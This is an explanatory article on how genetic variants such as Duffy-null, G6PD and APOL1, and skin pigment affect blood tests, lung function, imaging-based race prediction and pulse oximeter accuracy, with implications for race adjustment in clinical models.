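The US National Cancer Institute has since revised the scale that most cancer trials use to grade side effects, effective January 2026. A neutrophil count between 1.0 and 1.5 is now grade 1, the mildest, instead of grade 2. *A paradigm shift in neutrophil adverse event grading* (Merz, 2025) estimates that about a quarter of healthy Duffy-null adults had grade 1 or 2 neutropenia on the old scale before any treatment. On the new scale, fewer than 10% should have grade 1, and very few should have grade 2.

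### One patient and two sets of limits

Clozapine is the most effective drug for people with schizophrenia who have not responded to other medicines. In about 0.4% of users, it lowers the neutrophil count below 0.5, which can be fatal, so British patients taking it must have regular blood tests. The clozapine registries set two series of neutrophil limits. Both also include limits for total white cells, which the table omits.

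| Result | Standard limits | Limits for Duffy-null patients | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 2.0 or more | 1.5 or more | Start or continue |
| Amber | 1.5 to just under 2.0 | 1.0 to just under 1.5 | Continue, with blood tests at least twice a week |
| Red | Under 1.5 | Under 1.0 | Stop immediately |

The NHS Genomics Education Programme's *Patient due to start clozapine* gives the example of a patient with a neutrophil count of 1.7 × 10⁹/L before the first dose. Under the standard limits, this patient cannot start the drug. If a test shows that the patient is Duffy-null, the same count is a green result and treatment can begin.

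If the count later fell to 1.3, the standard limits would require the patient to stop clozapine at once, and a second red result the next day would put the patient on a national register of people who must not restart it. Under the Duffy-null limits, the patient would keep taking clozapine and have more frequent tests.

A doctor who applied the lower limits to every Black patient would help many of them but endanger others. A Black patient without the Duffy-null genotype would typically start with a count near 4.4, so a result of 1.3 would be a fall of about 70%, probably caused by the drug. Only 3 of the 1,220 Black UK Biobank participants without the genotype had a count below 1.5. Under the same rule, the doctor would also stop clozapine for a White or Middle Eastern patient whose low count was explained by the genotype.

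Murtough and colleagues recommend a genetic test for everyone who starts clozapine. At a London mental health service they cite, patients waited an average of 8.8 years for a doctor to recognise that their low counts were harmless. An international panel convened by Siskind, Northwood and colleagues recommends that doctors consider stopping the drug only when the count falls below 1.0, or below 0.5 for Duffy-null patients.

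### G6PD and HbA1c

HbA1c is the share of a person's haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached. Glucose attaches gradually over a red cell's life, normally about four months, so the test reflects average blood sugar over recent weeks. The enzyme G6PD protects red cells from chemical damage. Genetic variants that weaken this enzyme shorten the cells' lives, leaving less time for glucose to attach, so HbA1c underestimates the patient's average blood sugar.

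In *Impact of common genetic determinants of Hemoglobin A1c on type 2 diabetes*, Wheeler, Leong and colleagues (2017) analysed data from up to 159,940 people without diabetes. One G6PD variant, G202A, was present in 11% of gene copies among African Americans and absent from the European and Asian samples. The gene is on the X chromosome, so men have only one copy. HbA1c was 0.81 percentage points lower in men with the variant than in other men, and 0.68 points lower in women with two copies.

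Doctors usually diagnose diabetes at an HbA1c of 6.5%. Wheeler and colleagues calculated that the equivalent threshold is 5.7% for men with the variant, 5.8% for women with two copies and 6.2% for women with one. They estimated that, because of this variant, screening with HbA1c alone would miss diabetes in about 650,000 African American adults.

HbA1c also misses many people with diabetes for other reasons. In five of the study populations, 767 people had undiagnosed diabetes according to a fasting glucose test, and 390 of them had an HbA1c below 6.5%. Correcting for variants that affect red cells moved only five of the 390 above the threshold. The G6PD variant therefore explains a small share of missed diabetes overall, but it has a large effect on the people who carry it. In *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance* (2026), a study of Africans living in America, HbA1c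 detected none of the people with both G6PD deficiency and abnormal blood sugar control. Everyone with the deficiency had an HbA1c below 5.7%, the lower threshold that the researchers used.

Delayed diagnosis may give diabetes more time to cause harm. Martin, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, found G202A in 15.1% of Black men in UK Biobank and a different G6PD variant in about 1.5% of Asian men in two British databases. Fewer than 1 in 50 affected men had a recorded diagnosis of G6PD deficiency. Men with either variant were diagnosed with diabetes an average of 4.1 years later than other men, although the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 7.7 years. Their odds of damage to small blood vessels, mostly in the eyes, were 1.37 times those of other men.

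Martin and colleagues also showed how the error enters a prediction model, using two hypothetical 40-year-old Black men, one with the variant and one without, who had the same weight, smoking habits and family history. A risk calculator that many British family doctors use gave both men a 48.6% chance of developing diabetes within ten years. The researchers then entered the average HbA1c of men who were later diagnosed with diabetes, which was 6.2% for those without the variant and 5.6% for those with it. The estimated risk rose to 71% for the man without the variant and fell to 30% for the man with it. Only the man without the variant would qualify for preventive treatment and yearly tests.

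Adjusting for race would be a poor way to correct this error. If doctors used the 5.7% threshold for all Black men, it would be wrong for more than 80% of them and give some a false diagnosis. A correction based on group averages could be worse. African Americans have a higher average HbA1c than Americans of European ancestry, mostly for demographic and metabolic reasons. Lowering every Black patient's result to remove that difference would hide even more diabetes in people with the G6PD variant.

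### APOL1 and kidney disease

The APOL1 protein circulates in the blood and kills trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. Two variants, G1 and G2, allow it to kill a strain that resists the usual form. But when kidney cells produce the altered protein, it can form pores in their membranes and damage the filters that keep protein out of the urine.

About 13% of African Americans have two risk copies, in any combination of G1 and G2. The variants are most common in West Africa, very rare in Ethiopia and almost absent in people without recent African ancestry. Kopp, Nelson and colleagues (2011) found two risk copies in 72% of African Americans with focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring disease of the kidney's filters. The odds ratio was 17. Even so, most people with two copies never develop kidney disease.

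The variants also affect how quickly existing kidney disease gets worse. Parsa, Kao and colleagues (2013) followed Black patients whose doctors had attributed their kidney disease to high blood pressure. Kidney function failed or fell by roughly half in 58% of those with two risk copies and 37% of the others. A trial of inaxaplin, a drug that blocks the pores, provides further evidence of cause and effect. Protein in the urine fell by an average of 48% in 13 patients, though the trial had no placebo group (Egbuna, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2023).

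The size of the risk may depend on where people live and which kidney diseases they have. In Ghana and Nigeria, Gbadegesin, Ulasi and colleagues (2025) found that two risk copies raised the odds of chronic kidney disease by only 25%. One risk copy raised the odds by 18%, although earlier American studies had suggested that a single copy did little harm.

A model that uses race in place of APOL1 genotype applies a group's average added risk to everyone in it. If two risk copies double a person's risk and 13% of a group have them, the group's average risk is 1.13 times that of people without them. A model that multiplies everyone's risk by 1.13 overestimates it for 87% of the group and predicts little more than half the true risk for the other 13%.

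### Correcting a measurement or predicting a risk

Duffy-null and G6PD variants shift a measurement, so the remedy is to use a different normal range or threshold, or another test, such as fasting glucose. APOL1 variants change the risk of kidney disease itself, so they belong in the model as a predictor. Recalibrating kidney tests until people with and without these variants had the same results would hide real disease.

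Wheeler and colleagues identified 19 variants that affect HbA1c through blood sugar and 22 that affect it through red cells. Each blood-sugar variant that raised HbA1c also raised the odds of later diabetes by about 5%, although this pattern did not appear among African Americans. The red-cell variants had no overall effect on those odds.

A model can become less accurate if it treats a measurement error as a difference in risk. Suppose 10% of men have diabetes, whether or not they carry the G6PD variant, and doctors diagnose it only from HbA1c. They detect half the cases among men without the variant and a tenth of the cases among men with it. The records will show diabetes in 5% of the first group and 1% of the second. A model trained on those records, with the variant as an input, will predict an 80% lower risk of diabetes for men with the variant. The model can learn the right correction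 only from a label that does not depend on HbA1c, such as a diagnosis based on glucose.

### How much a blood test reveals about race

A neutrophil count alone gives a model some information about race. If the counts in Legge and colleagues' data follow bell curves, the AUROC for distinguishing Black participants from everyone else is about 0.74. Nearly all of that signal comes from the Duffy-null genotype. A Black participant with the genotype has a lower count than a random participant of another ethnicity about 80% of the time, compared with 46% for a Black participant without it, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

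The signal is weaker in the United States, where more Black patients lack the genotype. VUMC News' *genotype specific blood counts* (2022) reports that 65% of 3,739 Black patients in a Tennessee biobank had the genotype. With that share and the British averages, the AUROC would fall to about 0.68. African Americans have some European ancestry on average, and one working copy of the gene from any ancestor is enough for a normal count.

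HbA1c is less informative because far fewer people have the relevant variant. Wheeler and colleagues' figures imply an AUROC of about 0.87 for distinguishing African American men with G202A from those without it. But if 11% of the men in one group had the variant, none in another did, and the groups were otherwise identical, HbA1c would distinguish the groups with an AUROC of only 0.54. A model that also received glucose results could do better, because a low HbA1c with ordinary glucose is typical of the variant, but it would have no such clue for the 89% of men in the first group without the variant.

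## Bone, body shape, lungs and other tissue differences

The Duffy-null variant changes a blood count through a single gene. Lung volume, bone density and breast tissue depend on many genes and on food, exercise, illness and air quality, so an average difference between groups is much harder to trace to a cause. Most of these differences are modest compared with the variation within each group. The pigment at the back of the eye differs more, and neural networks could still predict race from images of infants' eyes after researchers had removed the colour.

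### Lung volume

To measure lung volume, a doctor asks the patient to take a full breath and blow it all out into a machine called a spirometer. The total is the forced vital capacity (FVC), and the amount in the first second is the FEV1. Among US adults surveyed between 2007 and 2012, the average FVC was 4.3 litres for White people and 3.6 litres for Black people, according to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*. The standard deviations were 1.1 and 1.0 litres, so the gap is about 0.67 standard deviations. If lung volumes follow bell curves, the AUROC for telling the groups apart is:

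Φ(0.67/√2) ≈ 0.68

If one Black adult and one White adult were picked at random, the White adult would have larger lungs 68% of the time. About a quarter of Black adults would have larger lungs than the average White adult.

These figures combine men and women of all ages, which widens the spread, so the two groups probably overlap less among people of the same age, sex and height. But height and age explain little of the gap between the groups. Average heights differed by only about 1 cm, and the Black participants were younger, which should have given them slightly larger lungs.

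Lung volumes also differ within continents. *Geographical variation in lung function* (Burney, Potts and colleagues, 2024) compared healthy people over 40 who had never smoked, at 41 sites around the world. Men in Ife, Nigeria, had an average FVC of 3.18 litres, while men in Chikwawa, Malawi, averaged 3.65 litres despite being slightly shorter. Relative to the spread at each site, that gap is a little larger than the one between Black and White Americans. The ratio of FEV1 to FVC, which falls when the airways are obstructed, hardly varied between world regions, so the regional differences are in lung size rather than airway obstruction.

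### Is it the length of the trunk?

The oldest explanation for the American gap is body shape. The lungs are in the trunk, so a person with long legs may have smaller lungs than someone of the same height with short legs. Researchers measure this proportion with the Cormic index, which is sitting height divided by standing height. *Rhino Conjunctivitis and Asthma Among Seafood Processing Workers in Greenland* uses average values of 0.54 for Inuit and 0.52 for Europeans. At a height of 170 cm, that is a 3.4 cm difference in sitting height. The Inuit workers had larger lungs than expected for their height, and correcting for the longer trunk made the two groups similar. If the index had a standard deviation of 0.015 in both populations, about 9% of Europeans would have a higher value than the average Inuit.

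Studies conflict on how much sitting height explains the difference in lung function between Black and White Americans. Harik-Khan, Muller and Wise (2004), in *Racial Difference in Lung Function in African-American and White Children*, studied 1,462 healthy, non-smoking children aged 8 to 17 from the national survey NHANES III. The Black children were taller and heavier but had smaller lungs. Adjusting for sitting height reduced the gap by 42–53%. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023), which also used NHANES III, with 6,984 participants, found that sitting height made predictions of lung function slightly more precise but did not explain the differences between racial and ethnic groups.

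Two studies of limb bones also count against the body-shape explanation. Burney, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Fibular length and vital capacity*, measured the lower legs of 5,500 adults in several parts of the world. If long legs meant small lungs, FVC should fall as the lower leg makes up more of a person's height, but the estimates for men and women pointed slightly the other way, and neither was statistically significant. Even at the lower confidence limits, a large increase of 0.05 in the ratio of lower leg to height would reduce FVC by only about 17 ml in men and 37 ml in women, compared with an American gap of about 700 ml. In *Explaining ethnic disparities in lung function among young adults*, a small pilot study, adjusting for the length of the arm bones did not shrink the gap between ethnic groups. Still, limb bones are only an indirect measure of the trunk, so these results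 don't refute the finding in American children.

Body shape is also not purely inherited. In *Socioeconomic Status and Longitudinal Lung Function of Healthy Mexican Children*, children from poorer families had smaller lungs, were shorter for their age and had relatively short legs. Disease can change proportions too. In *Cormic Index Profile of Children with Sickle Cell Anaemia in Lagos, Nigeria*, girls over ten with the disease had relatively shorter trunks than healthy girls, perhaps because it narrows the discs of the spine. Adjusting for sitting height may therefore remove some effects of poverty or illness along with those of inheritance.

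### Ancestry, poverty and air

Kumar and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic ancestry in lung-function predictions*, tested whether lung function was linked to genetic ancestry among people who all identified as African American. In 777 young adults, those with a higher share of African ancestry had lower FEV1 and FVC. The same pattern appeared in two other cohorts of 813 and 579 people. A model that included ancestry predicted lung function better than the standard equations did, and using it changed the severity category of 4–5% of patients with asthma.

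The review *Mapping asthma-associated variants in admixed populations* reports that Ortega and colleagues later found that FVC was 11.8 ml lower for each additional percentage point of African ancestry. Among Black participants in *All of Us*, the standard deviation of African ancestry was 10.9 percentage points, so a difference of one standard deviation corresponds to about 130 ml of FVC. The standard deviation of FVC among Black adults is about 1,000 ml, so ancestry would account for less than 2% of the variance and would poorly predict an individual patient's FVC.

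The same slope predicts an implausibly large gap between groups. Average African ancestry differs by roughly 80 percentage points between Black and White Americans, which would predict a gap of more than 900 ml, but the national survey shows 700 ml. The studies covered different people and adjusted for different factors, so the two numbers need not match, but the difference is a reason not to extend the slope from one group to another.

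Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that social and environmental exposures could have influenced the association with ancestry, according to UCSF's (2010) announcement of their results. *Genomic supremacy* (Cerdeña, Grubbs and Non, 2022) describes one way this could happen. African Americans with more African ancestry may have darker skin and face more discrimination, and so be more likely to live or work in polluted air. If doctors then used ancestry to decide what counts as normal, they would treat damaged lungs as healthy. Cerdeña and colleagues argue for this explanation but don't measure how much of the association it accounts for.

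Direct measurements of living conditions have so far explained only a small part of the gap. In the study by Harik-Khan and colleagues, socioeconomic factors and blood levels of antioxidant vitamins explained another 7–10% of the gap beyond the share explained by sitting height. Birth weight explained 3–5% among the younger children. Tobacco smoke at home explained 1% of the difference in girls' FEV1, and maternal smoking during pregnancy had no significant effect. Between 37% and 50% of the gap remained unexplained. The analysis did not include outdoor air pollution.

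Some researchers attribute the unexplained part to genes. *Etiology of ethnic differences in childhood spirometry* reports that South Asian children had an FVC 11% lower than that of White children of the same height and sex. Adjusting for social background, growth before birth and environmental exposures hardly changed the figure, and the researchers suggested that the difference was mainly genetic. But the unexplained part also includes the effects of any exposures that a study measured badly or not at all. If 60% of the variation in a poverty score within each group were random error, adjusting for the score would remove only 40% of a gap caused entirely by poverty.

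Lung specialists broadly accept that both ancestry and environment contribute to group differences in lung function. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* takes this view. Specialists still disagree about how much each contributes, whether trunk length explains half of the gap or almost none of it, and whether smaller lungs in a disadvantaged group are normal or a sign of harm. The answer to the last question determines whether a lung-function equation should include race.

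### Bone density

Black adults in the United States have denser bones on average than White adults, but the gap is smaller than the spread within either group. For example, if the gap were 0.6 standard deviations, bone density alone would distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of 0.66. Bone is an obvious candidate for the source of the racial signal in X-rays, but neural networks could still recognise race after researchers limited the brightness of the bones.

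Several causes could contribute to the difference. Bone responds to load, so heavier people and those who do more weight-bearing exercise tend to have denser bones. Calcium and vitamin D help maintain bone, but vitamin D cannot explain this gap because Black Americans tend to have lower blood levels of it. Genes also affect bone density, but an association with African ancestry would need the same caution as in the lung studies, since weight, diet and work can also vary with ancestry.

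Part of any gap in measured bone density may come from how the scan calculates it. The standard bone scan, DXA, divides a bone's mineral content by the area of its image, not by the bone's volume. If one bone is 10% larger than another in every dimension but made of identical material, it contains 33% more mineral and has a 21% larger image, so its measured density is 10% higher.

Doctors usually convert bone density to a T-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for healthy young adults, and diagnose osteoporosis at −2.5 or lower. The result depends on whose average they use. For example, a Black woman with a density of 0.62 g/cm² would have a T-score of −2.0, above the threshold, if the reference had an illustrative average of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.12. If the reference were instead young Black women, with an average of 0.94 and the same standard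 deviation, the same density would give her a T-score of −2.7 and a diagnosis of osteoporosis.

T-scores commonly compare patients of every race with one reference group of young White women. Scanners also report Z-scores, which compare patients with people their own age, and manufacturers often use race-specific reference data for these. A model trained on Z-scores may therefore receive information about race from the reference data as well as from the bone measurements. A model trained on diagnoses will reproduce whichever convention the hospital followed.

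### Breast density and body fat

Radiologists grade breast density on a mammogram from A (almost entirely fatty) to D (extremely dense). Dense tissue can hide a tumour and is also a strong risk factor for breast cancer. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (Khara, Trivedi and colleagues, 2024) used 69,697 examinations from hospitals in Atlanta. Radiologists had graded the breasts as C or D in 40% of Black women's examinations, 52% of White women's and 73% of Asian women's.

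The density grades overlap heavily between groups. A random examination of a White woman has a higher grade than one of a Black woman 39% of the time, a lower grade 25% of the time and the same grade 36% of the time. This gives an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.69 for Asian and Black women. A network that Khara and colleagues trained to distinguish Black from White women on the mammograms was correct about 87% of the time, so it must have used much more than the density grade.

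These comparisons do not adjust for age or weight, and breasts tend to become less dense as women age or gain weight. Women under 50 accounted for about 44% of the examinations of Asian women, compared with 26% for Black women and 22% for White women. Age may therefore explain part of the high density among Asian women. Black women were slightly younger than White women, so age cannot explain why their breasts were less dense.

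Body weight might carry information about race. In the US survey that supplied the lung volumes, average BMI was 30.6 among Black adults and 28.4 among White adults, with standard deviations of 8.1 and 6.5. Using BMI alone to distinguish the two groups gives an AUROC of about 0.58. BMI is a crude measure of body composition because it does not distinguish fat from muscle or show where the fat is, and the diabetes research that Misra reviewed suggests that the location of fat matters.

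Combining a few such measurements adds little. If lung volume, BMI and breast density were independent, the best combination of all three would reach an AUROC of about 0.71, compared with 0.68 for lung volume alone. However, an image contains far more than three measurements.

### Pigment in the retina

Melanin, the pigment that colours skin, is also found in the tissue behind the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*, calculated a pigment score from eye photographs of 44,320 UK Biobank participants. The score was 1.15 standard deviations higher for Black participants than for White participants, and 1.49 higher for Chinese participants than for White participants. These differences are adjusted for reported skin and hair colour, among other things,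 so the unadjusted gaps are probably larger.

The ethnic groups still overlapped. When Rajesh and colleagues divided the range of scores into fifths, every fifth included members of every ethnic group, except that the palest had no Chinese participants. The difference between the UK Biobank and Tanzanian photographs was much larger. The middle half of scores ran from −10 to 10 in UK Biobank and from 36 to 45 in Tanzania. Some of that difference could come from the equipment, since the photographs were taken in different places.

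The evidence for a genetic contribution is stronger for this score than for lungs. Among 37,067 people of European ancestry, Rajesh and colleagues found 20 places in the genome that affect the score, and earlier studies had already linked 17 of them to the colour of hair, skin or eyes. Poverty was only very weakly associated with the score. People in the most deprived fifth of areas scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the least deprived fifth.

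Some developers use only a map of the blood vessels because race is so easy to predict from colour photographs. Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias*, tested whether this removes the information about race. They used 4,095 photographs of 94 Black and 151 White infants screened for an eye disease of premature babies. One network produced a grey map by estimating the probability that each pixel belonged to a major vessel. They then trained other networks to predict parent-reported race from different versions of the map.

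The researchers first removed differences in brightness by setting every pixel with any chance of being a vessel to white. They then removed differences in width by thinning each vessel to a line one pixel wide. Finally, they repeated this using only pixels that the first network had classed as vessel with high confidence. *Not Color Blind* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives the AUROCs for infants whose images were not used to train the networks.

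| Image | AUROC for one image | AUROC for all of an infant's images |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Grey vessel map | 0.959 | 0.995 |
| Black-and-white vessel map | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Lines one pixel wide | 0.944 | 0.990 |
| The same, at least 78% confidence | 0.795 | 0.943 |
| The same, at least 94% confidence | 0.606 | 0.677 |

Illness is an unlikely explanation, because three experts agreed that all the infants had normal vessels, and none of them had been treated for the disease. Vessel width, which some earlier studies found to differ between ethnic groups, cannot explain why race could still be identified from lines one pixel wide.

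Coyner and colleagues suspect that the signal comes from the network that drew the maps. White babies made up 93% of its training data, and it marked more vessel pixels in White infants' eyes. If it misses faint vessels against a dark background, the pattern of missing lines could indicate pigmentation even though the map has no colour. This would also explain why the signal faded as the researchers removed the less certain pixels, although that step removes real anatomy too. One weakness of this explanation is that the network was trained only on grey images with adjusted contrast. The researchers also could not rule out a subtle difference in the vessels themselves. Retraining the mapping network on equal numbers of dark and pale eyes would help show whether the signal comes from the network or the vessels.

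### Separating genes from surroundings

A difference in averages between groups does not show that the cause is genetic, even for a strongly inherited trait. Height is largely inherited within most populations, but children of South Asian descent in Britain were 0.56 standard deviations taller than children of the same age and sex in India, according to *Challenges in Collating Spirometry Reference Data for South-Asian Children*.

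Such migrant studies compare people of similar descent in different surroundings. If a gap shrinks after migration, living conditions probably caused part of it. But migrants are not a random sample of the population they left, and the place of origin matters. In the same study, South Asian children's FEV1 was between 4% and 19% below the prediction for White Europeans, depending on the centre. Children at one centre in Delhi had larger lungs than those at most other centres, including some in Britain, a difference that comparing India as a whole with Britain would have hidden.

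Admixture studies use people with recent ancestors from several continents. Kumar and colleagues compared overall ancestry, which can vary with skin colour and income. A stricter method compares the ancestry of each stretch of DNA. Two people who both have 80% African ancestry may have inherited a particular stretch from different continents, and others cannot see this difference or treat them differently because of it. *Genomic Regions 10q22.2, 17q21.31, and 2p23.1* applied this method to 958 Brazilian children and found three regions where African ancestry was associated with a lower ratio of FEV1 to FVC. The result gives researchers specific genes to test, but it concerns airway obstruction and so does little to explain the gap in lung volume.

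Comparing siblings would be the cleanest test, because siblings with mixed ancestry inherit slightly different shares of it. Their skin colour can still differ, though, and affect how people treat them. The main obstacle is the number of sibling pairs needed. If siblings typically differed by 3 percentage points in African ancestry, the slope that Ortega and colleagues found would predict a difference in FVC of only 35 ml. If differences in siblings' FVC from other causes had a standard deviation of 600 ml after allowing for age, sex and height, researchers would need about 2,250 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

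## Pulse oximeters, electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound

Skin pigment can distort medical measurements that don't involve images. A pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen, tends to read slightly higher in people with dark skin. The difference is too small to identify a patient's race, but it can cause doctors and prediction models to miss dangerously low oxygen. Electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound don't use light, so any information about race in them must come from something other than skin pigment.

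### How a pulse oximeter works

Oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that carries oxygen. It is usually about 95% or more in healthy people. The most reliable measurement requires a sample of arterial blood. A pulse oximeter estimates saturation without drawing blood, by sending red light (a wavelength of about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 900 to 940 nanometres) through the finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen does. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more infrared light, but the difference is smaller.

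Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb a steady amount of light. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so a small part of the absorption rises and falls with the pulse. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the detected light by the steady part. It then divides the red result by the infrared one. *Exploring the bias*, a simulation study of skin colour, describes this "ratio of ratios", R, as the basis of the method:

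R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

Light scatters in tissue in complicated ways, so manufacturers use measurements as well as theory to calculate saturation from R. They ask healthy volunteers to breathe air with less and less oxygen, take arterial blood at each step, and fit a calibration curve to the results. A common textbook approximation is a saturation of 110 − 25R per cent, so an R of 0.6 gives 95% and an R of 1 gives 85%.

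### Why melanin does not cancel out

Melanin does not pulse, so it should not affect R. Suppose it blocks half of the red light. The steady part of the signal falls from 1,000 units to 500 and the pulsing part falls from 10 to 5, so the pulsing part is still 1% of the steady part.

This argument holds only for light of a single wavelength. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (Pologe, You and colleagues, 2025) explains that the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in ordinary oximeters emit a range of wavelengths that can span more than 80 nanometres. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths more strongly, so the red light that gets through has a longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much less of this longer-wavelength light. The pulsing part of the red signal therefore shrinks relative to the steady part, which lowers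 R and raises the displayed saturation.

Suppose a red LED emits equal amounts of light at two wavelengths. In blood with little oxygen, each pulse reduces the shorter wavelength by 1.2% and the longer one by 0.8%, an average of 1%. If melanin lets through 40% of the shorter wavelength and 60% of the longer one, the average becomes 0.96%. If each pulse reduces the infrared light by 1%, R falls from 1 to 0.96, and the displayed saturation rises from 85% to 86%.

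The error grows as blood oxygen falls, because only haemoglobin without oxygen has such a steep absorption curve near 660 nanometres. Haemoglobin with and without oxygen both have fairly flat curves in the infrared, so no matching error arises there to cancel the error in the red.

Pologe and colleagues tested the explanation with dark nail polish, which shifted the centre of a red LED's light by about 7 nanometres. They pumped human blood through artificial fingers and placed a glass slide, either clear or coated with the polish, in the light path. The polish raised the readings of an LED oximeter, more so at lower saturations, but not those of a laser prototype. They then tested oximeters on 18 volunteers, nine with very dark skin and nine with very light skin. The errors had a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points for two LED oximeters and 1.9 for the laser device (variances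 of about 5.5 and 3.5). The sample was small, and Pologe works for the company that developed the laser oximeter.

Other evidence supports at least part of this account. *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement* (Blaney and Fantini, 2026) reports simulations in which the calibration curve changed with melanin for LEDs but not for lasers. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes an experiment on Hampshire pigs, which have patches of dark and pale skin. Red light was less sensitive to changes in oxygen where the skin was dark.

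*Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions* also found a lower R with more melanin, but attributed it to melanin absorbing red light more strongly than infrared. That difference alone should cancel out in the ratio, so the explanation works only if melanin also changes something else, such as the paths the detected light takes through the finger.

### Missed low oxygen in hospital patients

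Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. Among oximeter readings of 92–96% at the University of Michigan Hospital, true oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of those from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation hardly changed the gap. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

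In the Michigan data, the AUROC for detecting a true saturation below 88% was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. Adding the same amount to every reading would not lower the AUROC, because it would not change the patients' ranking. Black patients' readings may therefore also have been less consistent, or more of these patients may have had a true saturation close to 88%. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of general wards in US veterans' hospitals, supports the first possibility, as it reports both a larger average error and less consistent readings among Black patients.

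Later studies mostly found the same pattern, though often with a smaller gap. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, a study of 1,061 patients, reports that oximeters missed low oxygen at a rate of 9.6% in Black children and 5.8% in White children. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study of intensive care patients in which Henry and colleagues found rates of 6.2% for Black patients, 6.6% for Asian and American Indian patients, and 3.6% for White patients.

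Not every study found a clinically important difference. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* compared 4,030 pairs of measurements from 579 patients whose skin colour researchers had graded on a scale. Average errors differed by about 0.9 percentage points between the extreme groups, whether the researchers grouped patients by skin colour or by race, and they judged the association too weak to matter clinically. Skin colour also varied widely within each racial category, so studies that use race as a proxy for skin colour put many people in the wrong comparison group.

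*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study by an oximeter manufacturer, objects that Sjoding and colleagues and most later researchers pooled data from different companies' devices. The manufacturer has an interest in that argument, but devices do differ. The same paper cites a study of Covid patients by Crooks and colleagues, in which oximeters read too high at true saturations of 85–89% by an average of 5.8 points in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in White patients. Pigment alone seems unlikely to explain that ranking.

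### Studies that measured skin tone

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone directly instead of using race as a proxy. They recruited 903 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units, deliberately including many with dark skin. They tested five models of fingertip oximeter that the National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to Covid patients at home, and collected 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements.

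A spectrophotometer, which measures the light that a surface reflects, took four readings from the back of each patient's hand. The researchers used them to calculate the individual typology angle (ITA), where L* is the skin's lightness and b* its yellowness:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

Paler skin has a higher skin-color angle. At the same true oxygen saturation, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher, depending on the model, for a patient with typical dark skin (−44°) than for one with typical light skin (46°).

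That small difference meant the oximeters missed low oxygen levels much more often in patients with dark skin. NHS advice told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true saturation was 92% or less, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 7.6–62.2% of measurements for dark skin and 1.2–26.9% for light skin. The ranges are wide because some models read much higher than others regardless of skin tone.

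Such a small shift can greatly change how many readings fall above a threshold. Suppose patients have a true saturation of 92% and an oximeter's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the average error is zero, 16% of the readings will be above 94%, but if the oximeter reads 1.5 points too high on average, 40% will be. A difference of 0.9 points, like the one in the largely negative study of 579 patients, would raise the share from 16% to 29%.

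All five oximeter models tended to overestimate low saturations and underestimate high ones. At high saturations, the higher readings in patients with dark skin were often closer to the truth, so these patients had fewer false alarms. Martin and colleagues therefore found no consistent relationship between skin tone and root mean square error, the overall measure of accuracy in the current international standard. In the bell-curve example, a shift of 1.5 points raises this error only from 2.0 to 2.5 points.

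The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers can worsen the effect of skin tone, so the results may overstate the problem for people at home. But the pattern also appears in healthy people. Martin and colleagues cite *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb, Auchus and colleagues, 2024), in which nine of the 11 devices tested in the laboratory performed worse in volunteers with the darkest skin.

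### The unfinished US guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect oximeter accuracy. It held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024 and issued new draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, on 7 January 2025. The draft recommends that manufacturers test each new device on at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. Martin and colleagues report that the current international standard requires only ten people. A proposed revision would raise the minimum to 24, according to Pologe and colleagues.

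Under the FDA draft, the root mean square error should be below 3 points. The average error should also differ between skin-tone groups by less than 3.5 points at true saturations of 70–85%, and by less than 1.5 points above 85%. The same limits apply to the change in average error across a 100° difference in ITA.

Martin and colleagues argue that the 1.5-point limit may be too loose, because it is at the upper end of the differences that led to such unequal rates of missed low oxygen in their study. However, a manufacturer would have to show with statistical confidence that its device's true difference is below the limit, so a measured difference of 1.4 points would usually be too large to pass.

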